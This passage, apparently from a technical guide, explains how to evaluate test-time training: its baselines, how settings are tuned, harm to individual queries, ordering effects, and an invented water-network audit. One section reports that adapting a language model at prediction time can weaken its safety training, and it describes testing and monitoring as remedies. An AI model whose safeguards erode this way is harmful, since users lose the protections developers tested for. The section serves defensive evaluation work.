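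Using a model with 8 billion weights, the full method solved 53.0% of ARC's public validation puzzles. Combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles, it reached 61.9%, about the average human score. Those were leading results in November 2024, but in December OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on a separate set of ARC puzzles that the organisers keep mostly private. The organisers have since released harder versions of the test.

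### Compared with learning from the prompt alone

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It needs no inner loop, so adaptation is only worthwhile if it works better than in-context learning.

Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, compare the two on a problem simple enough to analyse. Each prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow

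y = σ(β·x) + noise

The direction β and the polynomial curve σ are unknown and change from prompt to prompt. The input has d dimensions, but β always lies in the same r of them, which the model can learn in pre-training.

Earlier theory for one-layer transformers assumed that the curve σ was the same for every prompt, because the part of the network that fits σ learns only during pre-training. It also couldn't show that the error vanishes as the prompt gets longer, because the attention layer mixes unwanted powers of β·x into its output, and adding examples doesn't remove them.

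Kuwataka and Suzuki close both gaps by training on the examples in three stages. The model first finds a rough estimate of β, using its own unadapted output as the teacher. Gradient steps on the true answers then refine the estimate, and finally the model refits its last layer to the curve. Apart from constants and logarithms, the error above the noise is at most

1/√N_fit + 1/√m + √(r^(3/2) / N_dir)

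where N_dir examples refine the direction, N_fit examples fit the curve, and m is the width of the network. With a wide enough network, more examples bring the error as close to the noise as one likes. The number of examples needed depends on r but not on d, so the knowledge gained in pre-training still pays off after the weights change.

This guarantee covers one procedure and doesn't prove that in-context learning must fail in larger models. The paper's own experiment includes a case where in-context learning did well. The researchers pre-trained a two-layer GPT-2 on curves of this kind, each with a fixed cubic term and a quartic term of varying size. On new prompts from the same family, in-context learning already handled the changing curves well, and adaptation added almost nothing. When the cubic term also varied, which it had never done in pre-training, adaptation did much better than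 in-context learning, and its lead grew as the prompts got longer.

Results on language tasks fit this pattern. Akyürek and colleagues also tested adaptation on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks written in ordinary language, with ten examples per task. In-context learning scored 50.5% and adaptation 57.8%, a far smaller improvement than on ARC's unfamiliar puzzles. The gains were uneven, reaching 20 to 50 points on a few tasks with unusual rules, such as completing a sequence of nested brackets. On BIG-Bench Hard, a single adapter shared by all the tasks worked better than separate ones, the opposite of the result on ARC.

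## Judging whether adaptation was worth it

An adapted model can beat a frozen one for reasons that have little to do with the inner loop. It may have better starting weights or use more computation, or its designers may have tuned it on the test answers. When the inner loop does help, the reason matters, because the gain may disappear with a larger model or different data.

### Three reasons the inner loop might help

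*Shift correction* repairs the features of queries that differ from the training data, such as foggy photographs. *Property enforcement* makes a prediction obey a law that training enforced only on the training examples. *Specialisation* helps when a model is too small to fit all its data well, because adaptation improves the fit around the query and lets it get worse elsewhere.

These explanations predict different things, so a few experiments can help tell them apart.

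| Experiment | Shift correction | Property enforcement | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use queries from the training source | little or no gain | a gain if the frozen model breaks the law on them | a gain |
| Reuse the adapted weights on other queries | helps if they share the shift | helps little | does harm unless the queries are similar |
| Train a larger model | gain lasts while the shift still causes errors | gain lasts while violations do | gain shrinks |
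| Train on more data from the same source | gain lasts | gain shrinks as violations become rarer | gain lasts or grows |

Rotation prediction helped a lot on damaged photographs and hardly at all on undamaged ones, as shift correction predicts. The planetary model's gains are harder to attribute to one explanation. It improved on data from the training source, and improved more when each query had its own weights, as both property enforcement and specialisation predict. To distinguish between these two explanations, it would help to repeat the experiment with larger networks and to check whether the gains came mainly on queries where the frozen model badly violated the conservation laws. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

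### Too many concepts for one classifier

*Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) develops the specialisation explanation in detail. Today's large models, it points out, have already seen data like most of the queries they receive, and adaptation can help even when it uses only old training data. Neither distribution shift nor new information can explain the benefit in such cases.

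They start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents each meaningful concept, such as stripes or a beak, as a direction in its feature space. Let Φ(x) list the strength of all d₁ concepts in an input x, with at most s of them above zero. The right answer is a weighted sum of the concepts:

f(x) = ⟨Φ(x), w*⟩

The network has only d₂ features, far fewer than d₁, so the directions of different concepts have to overlap.

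An invented example shows why this causes trouble. Three concepts share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The last layer scores each concept by its inner product with a weight vector v, without a constant term, and the right score is 1 for all three. But the directions add up to zero, so the scores do too for any v, and they can't all be 1. The best compromise is v = 0, which scores everything 0. If a query involves only the first two concepts, however, v = (1, 1.73) scores both correctly. It scores the third concept −2, which does no harm because the query doesn't involve it.

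Hübotter and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. If the right answer is always 1 and the features are a random projection of the concepts, the best single last layer has an average squared error of

1 − d₂/d₁

With 4,096 concepts and 512 features, this is 0.875, only a little better than the error of 1 from always answering 0.

They then consider a last layer fitted to k labelled neighbours of the query. Under their assumptions, its squared error is at most a constant times

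σ² s ln(d₁/s) / k

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts appears only inside a logarithm, so a few neighbours can be enough even when there are a great many concepts. The assumptions are that inputs with similar features share concepts, that a few concepts explain a whole neighbourhood, and that fitting the last layer favours solutions that use few concepts. With s = 16, d₁ = 4,096 and k = 50, the formula gives about 1.8σ² before multiplying by the unknown constant. It therefore explains how the error scales but doesn't predict how large the gain will be.

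### Fifty neighbours on ImageNet

No list of the concepts in ImageNet exists, so Hübotter and colleagues approximated one. They started with the 512 features that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, computes for each image. They then used a *sparse autoencoder* to encode these features as 4,096 numbers, at most 16 of them above zero, and to reconstruct the features from those numbers.

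For each test image, their program found the 50 most similar training images and fitted a last layer to their labels, leaving the rest of the network frozen. This gave an accuracy of 72.56%, compared with 71.26% for a single last layer trained on all the data, each with a standard error of about 0.2 points. These results use the reconstructed features. With what appear to be the original features, accuracy rose from 78.33% to 79.39%.

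About 180 concepts were active somewhere in a typical neighbourhood. When the program also learned which concepts to ignore, it kept about 40 and still reached 72.64%. Keeping only the 16 or so concepts active in the query gave 71.51%, almost no better than the single last layer. The learned selection dropped about five of the query's concepts, and those five were probably misleading.

The last layer fitted to the reconstructed features and the one fitted to the selected concepts gave the same answer for about 89% of images. Hübotter and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary fitting also relies on few concepts. The evidence is weak because the two layers disagree on about 11% of images, far more than the gain of 1.3 points, so they could achieve that gain in different ways.

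They also took ten of the local last layers at random and tested them on all the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.6% with the single last layer to 36.4%. On ImageNet, it fell only from 78.3% to 77.0%. Almost any layer fitted to 50 examples would do worse on distant inputs, so these drops are consistent with the specialisation explanation but are only weak evidence for it.

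The scaling studies are a better test. Hübotter and colleagues varied the size of digit classifiers, networks built on CLIP's features, and Qwen2.5 language models, adapting language models with up to 7 billion weights. Adaptation helped in all three settings, but the gain shrank as the models grew. On the image tasks, the gain grew slightly with more training data, so adaptation did more than make up for a shortage of examples. On ImageNet, an intermediate number of neighbours worked best, because too few gave a noisy fit and too many brought in irrelevant concepts.

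The gain may also shrink because larger models make fewer errors for adaptation to remove, so the share of errors removed would be more informative than the difference in accuracy. Another weakness of the language-model result is that some of the neighbours, which came from the Pile, may have been new to Qwen2.5, whose training data aren't public. Hübotter and colleagues also leave open at which model size and computing budget adaptation becomes worthwhile, so their results don't show that it beats a larger frozen model.

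### Labelled neighbours and label-free losses

All these experiments trained on neighbours with known answers or, for language models, on real text. The inner loop lowered the main-task loss on examples close to the query, so unsurprisingly it tended to help on the query as well. The method is closer to Bottou and Vapnik's local learning than to rotation prediction, and Hübotter and colleagues distinguish it from the label-free methods used for shifted data.

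Part of the explanation also applies to label-free adaptation. If a model is too small for its data, some weights may suit one query better than the shared ones, whatever loss the inner loop uses to look for them. So it is reasonable to expect label-free adaptation to have more room to help in small models. The ImageNet test also suggests that the last layer can limit performance even when the features are good enough.

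Without labels, there is no assurance of finding those better weights. A rotation loss, unlike labels, provides no information about what each concept means near the query, and it could just as easily free capacity for detecting orientation. The error bound needs k labelled examples, so it doesn't apply to one unlabelled query. Label-free methods still depend on gradient alignment, which the designer has to measure.

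### Comparisons that isolate the inner loop

An evaluation should include at least four comparisons, because each removes a different rival explanation for the gain.

| Compare the adapted model with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| a jointly trained model, frozen | the gain beyond what the auxiliary loss achieves in training |
| the same starting weights after zero steps | the effect of the inner loop |
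| the zero-step prediction, adjusted directly to lower the auxiliary loss | the benefit of changing weights instead of outputs |
| the best frozen system that uses the same computation | whether the computation was well spent |

The zero-step comparison isn't enough to judge adaptation in a meta-trained model, because the model's starting weights may be worse than jointly trained ones, as in MT3. The measured gain then includes performance that meta-training lost and the inner loop only recovered.

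A prediction can be adjusted directly only if the auxiliary loss depends on it, as a loss based on a conservation law does. For methods that use altered copies of an image, the natural substitute is a vote among the predictions for the copies. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) included such a vote in a benchmark of 15 methods for models like CLIP, which classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions. TPT, a method from 2022, selects the copies with the most confident predictions and adjusts the description to make their average prediction more certain. ZERO takes a vote among the confident predictions without optimising anything. The table gives accuracy in percent for a small version of CLIP. It also gives calibration error, the average gap in points between a model's confidence and its accuracy, except for ZERO, which doesn't produce confidence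 levels.

| Method | Ten specialised datasets | ImageNet | Four variants of ImageNet | Calibration error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 55.8 | 58.2 | 40.7 | 2.0 |
| TPT | 57.8 | 60.7 | 43.8 | 11.3 |
| C-TPT | 57.4 | 60.4 | 42.7 | 6.8 |
| ZERO | 55.8 | 60.4 | 44.2 | none |

On ImageNet and its variants, voting did about as well as TPT, so the gradient steps added little. On the specialised datasets, which include aircraft models and satellite images, voting gave no gain and TPT gave two points. Whether the gradient steps seem worthwhile can therefore depend on the benchmark. When Sheng and colleagues ran TPT and six later single-image methods with the same model, descriptions and copies, none of the six beat TPT on the specialised datasets.

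The frozen model should also be a good one. TPT's gain on the specialised datasets fell from 2.0 points to 0.9 when Sheng and colleagues started from a version of CLIP with descriptions tuned on labelled ImageNet images. With a version trained to resist attacks, TPT lost 0.3 points, and five of the six single-image methods tested made results worse. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already benchmarked ten methods and found that the benefit depends heavily on the model being adapted. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing adaptation on the most robust model available for the task and tuning the simple baselines properly, since these can then match much more elaborate methods.

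### Choosing settings without the test answers

Researchers often try several learning rates and report the one that scored best on the test set. In real use, nobody has the correct answers needed to make that choice. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing settings is especially hard when weights carry over between batches, because each update changes the model that processes the next one.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by running each method with 8 or 16 combinations of settings and comparing several ways to choose among them. The table gives the resulting accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the network to treat altered copies of an image alike.

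| Basis for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Labels for 100 test images | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy on training-source images after adaptation | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Best settings on another benchmark | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Agreement between altered copies | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
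| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |

EATA was the best of these methods when its settings were chosen using all the test labels, but with settings from another benchmark it did worse than the frozen model. The worst criterion for choosing settings was usually the quantity the method optimises. Tent and EATA minimise entropy, and the run with the lowest entropy is the one that has collapsed. Choosing AdaContrast's settings by agreement between copies fails in the same way. MEMO was the least sensitive to its settings because it returns to its starting weights after every image, so the damage from a bad setting can't accumulate.

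Choosing settings with 100 labelled test images usually brought accuracy within a point of the best possible, though EATA still fell almost four points short. Accuracy measured on 100 images has a standard error of up to five points. But testing every setting on the same images makes comparisons between them more precise, and the main task is to reject settings that cause collapse. If no labels from the new source are available, Cygert and colleagues recommend judging a method by a signal it doesn't optimise. Rusak and colleagues suggest tuning on the ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for this purpose, then using the same settings on other datasets.

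An evaluator should ask how many combinations the researchers tried and how they chose the best one. If they chose it using the test answers, the score is an upper limit on what a user could expect.

### Queries that adaptation makes worse

An average gain can hide a good deal of harm. In classification, count the wrong answers that adaptation corrects, a, and the right answers that it spoils, b. Over n queries, the gain in accuracy is (a − b)/n, with a standard error of roughly

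√(a + b) / n

A net gain of 16 correct answers on 2,000 images could come from 16 corrections and no new mistakes, or from 116 corrections and 100 new mistakes. Accuracy rises by 0.8 points either way, but the standard error is 0.2 points in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the second gain could easily be chance. The second system would also be much harder to trust, because it introduces almost as many mistakes as it corrects. For numeric predictions, the equivalent of counting new mistakes is measuring the share of queries whose error rises and the size of the largest increases.

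Every report should include results on unshifted data, since most systems receive familiar inputs most of the time. A method that gains three points under a rare shift and loses half a point otherwise lowers average performance if the shift affects fewer than one query in seven.

Results on several kinds of shift matter too. Besides damaged images, Zhao and colleagues tested changes in the mix of classes and correlations that no longer hold, such as cows appearing on grass. No method handled all the common kinds of shift, even with the best settings. On DomainNet-126, which contains 126 kinds of object in different visual styles, Cygert and colleagues found that only AdaContrast beat the frozen model. The other six methods, including Tent, EATA and MEMO, did worse than the frozen model, even though the researchers used the test labels to choose settings for every method that had any to tune.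 Outside photography, *WiTTA-Bench* compares 20 methods for sensing people through WiFi signals, with separate tests for a new room, a new person and a new device.

Confidence needs to be measured separately from accuracy. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, TPT made CLIP 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but raised its calibration error from 2 points to 11. If a doctor or another program reviews only the cases where the model's confidence is low, such a model may send too few. Adaptation also made CLIP slightly worse at recognising when a photograph showed none of the listed classes.

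### Changing the stream

If a method resets after every query, the order of the queries can't affect its answers. Researchers can check the reset by running the test set backwards with the same random numbers for each query, and the answers should not change. When weights carry over from one query to the next, the results can depend on the order, as Tent's collapse on correlated images showed.

Zhou and colleagues give a formula for how much information correlation can destroy. Suppose the dependence between parts of the stream i steps apart is at most ϱ^i, for some ϱ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, a batch of B inputs is then worth only B/C independent ones, where

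C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

With ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, so a batch of 64 images may be only as informative as about 13 independent ones. Results from a shuffled stream can therefore overstate how well adaptation will work on video with the same batch size.

The length of the test stream also matters. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with settings taken from another benchmark and 60.4% with the best settings. On the stream of normal length, choosing settings the same way lowered its score by less than a percentage point.

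A few bad inputs can also make the answers to other inputs less accurate. Sheng and colleagues mixed images altered by an attacker into the stream and measured accuracy on the unaltered ones. Five of the eight methods that carry information from one input to the next lost more than a percentage point on average. One of them, a version of DMN, builds a classifier from stored features of earlier images. On satellite photographs, its accuracy fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, below the frozen model's 23.1%.

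A reasonable set of test streams would include one in the real order, one shuffled, one sorted by class, one several times longer than usual, and one with some corrupted or irrelevant inputs. If the method helps only on the shuffled stream, it isn't ready for a live feed.

### Testing the weights that give the answers

Developers normally test a model, freeze it and release it, so the test results describe the weights that users will get. With test-time training, developers usually test only the starting weights, while every answer comes from adapted weights that nobody has examined. A model may be accurate, well calibrated and well behaved before the inner loop but not after it. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that adapting a language model at prediction time can weaken its safety training.

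For a method that resets, a fairly simple remedy is to run every release test on the starting weights and the inner loop together, since they form a fixed procedure that turns a query into an answer. The developer has to repeat the tests after any change to the learning rate, the number of steps or the auxiliary loss, even if the starting weights stay the same. Tests of average accuracy aren't enough, because the inner loop may also affect other behaviour.

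When weights carry over from one query to the next, the answer also depends on all the earlier queries, and no test can cover every possible history. Developers can test copies of the weights saved at several points in long streams of queries, limit how far the weights may move, and monitor the deployed model. Limiting the movement also fits the theory, since Zhou and colleagues assume aligned gradients only within some radius of the starting weights and think the assumption is unlikely to hold everywhere.

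*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alarm for this purpose that needs no labels. It uses *sequential testing*, which checks the evidence again as each batch arrives while limiting the overall chance of a false alarm. It detected both harmful shifts and collapses caused by adaptation, not much later than an alarm that uses labels. The delays could still be too long where a late warning does far more harm than a false one. The method also assumes a particular relationship between its label-free signal and the true error. This assumption held in nearly all the cases tested, but a team with a new kind of data would have to collect labels for some of its stream to check it.

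### An audit of an invented report

Suppose a water company uses a neural network to estimate the flow through every pipe in a town from a few pressure sensors. At each junction, the water flowing in should equal the water flowing out plus what customers draw, which meters record. The auxiliary loss measures how far the predicted flows are from balancing. The company trained the network on winter data and tested it on 1,000 hours of summer data. It reported that "test-time training cut the mean squared error by 30%, from 10.0 to 7.0".

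The 10.0 belongs to an ordinary frozen network that never used the balance loss. The 7.0 belongs to a meta-tailored network that takes five inner steps per query and then resets. The company tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one with the lowest summer error. An auditor asks for more runs and gets these errors:

| System | Summer | Winter, new hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frozen network | 10.0 | 4.0 |
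| Frozen network trained with the balance loss | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Meta-tailored network, zero steps | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| The same, with its predicted flows adjusted until they balance | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Meta-tailored, five steps, settings chosen on summer data | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Meta-tailored, five steps, settings chosen on autumn data | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Larger frozen network with equal computation | 7.5 | 3.3 |

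The balance loss in training accounts for 1.0 of the reported reduction of 3.0, and the better starting weights account for another 1.1. The inner loop accounts for the other 0.9, but 0.4 of that disappears when the company has to choose the loop's settings without the summer answers. The remaining 0.5 is about 6% of the zero-step error. Adjusting the predicted flows directly would have achieved 0.2 of that 0.5 without changing any weights.

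In winter, the inner loop slightly increases the error, which suggests that it corrects for the change of season rather than helping a small network to specialise. The auditor also tests property enforcement by measuring the imbalance in the zero-step predictions. In winter, this imbalance is as small on new hours as on the training data, so there was little left to enforce, but in summer it is four times larger.

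The auditor then runs the summer hours in reverse order and gets identical predictions, so the reset works. An hour-by-hour comparison of the errors shows that, with the autumn settings, the inner loop makes 310 of the 1,000 predictions worse, including 46 of the 50 from hours when a pipe had burst. A burst pipe loses water that no meter records, so the true flows don't balance, and the inner loop pushes the predictions towards a law that no longer holds. It raises the average error by 6.0 in those 50 hours and lowers it by about 0.84 in the other 950, so the overall reduction of 0.5 conceals a serious failure during bursts, when engineers most need the estimates.

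When the inner loop takes five steps on a single copy of the input, a frozen network that uses the same amount of computation is about 11 times as large. The two systems have nearly the same error in summer, and the larger network is better in winter. The company hasn't measured the larger network's error during bursts, which the auditor still needs. The company should use the larger frozen network unless that error is too high or the network doesn't fit on its equipment. If the company keeps the inner loop, it should switch the loop off whenever a separate leak alarm sounds. With a perfect alarm, the summer error would fall to about 7.1.
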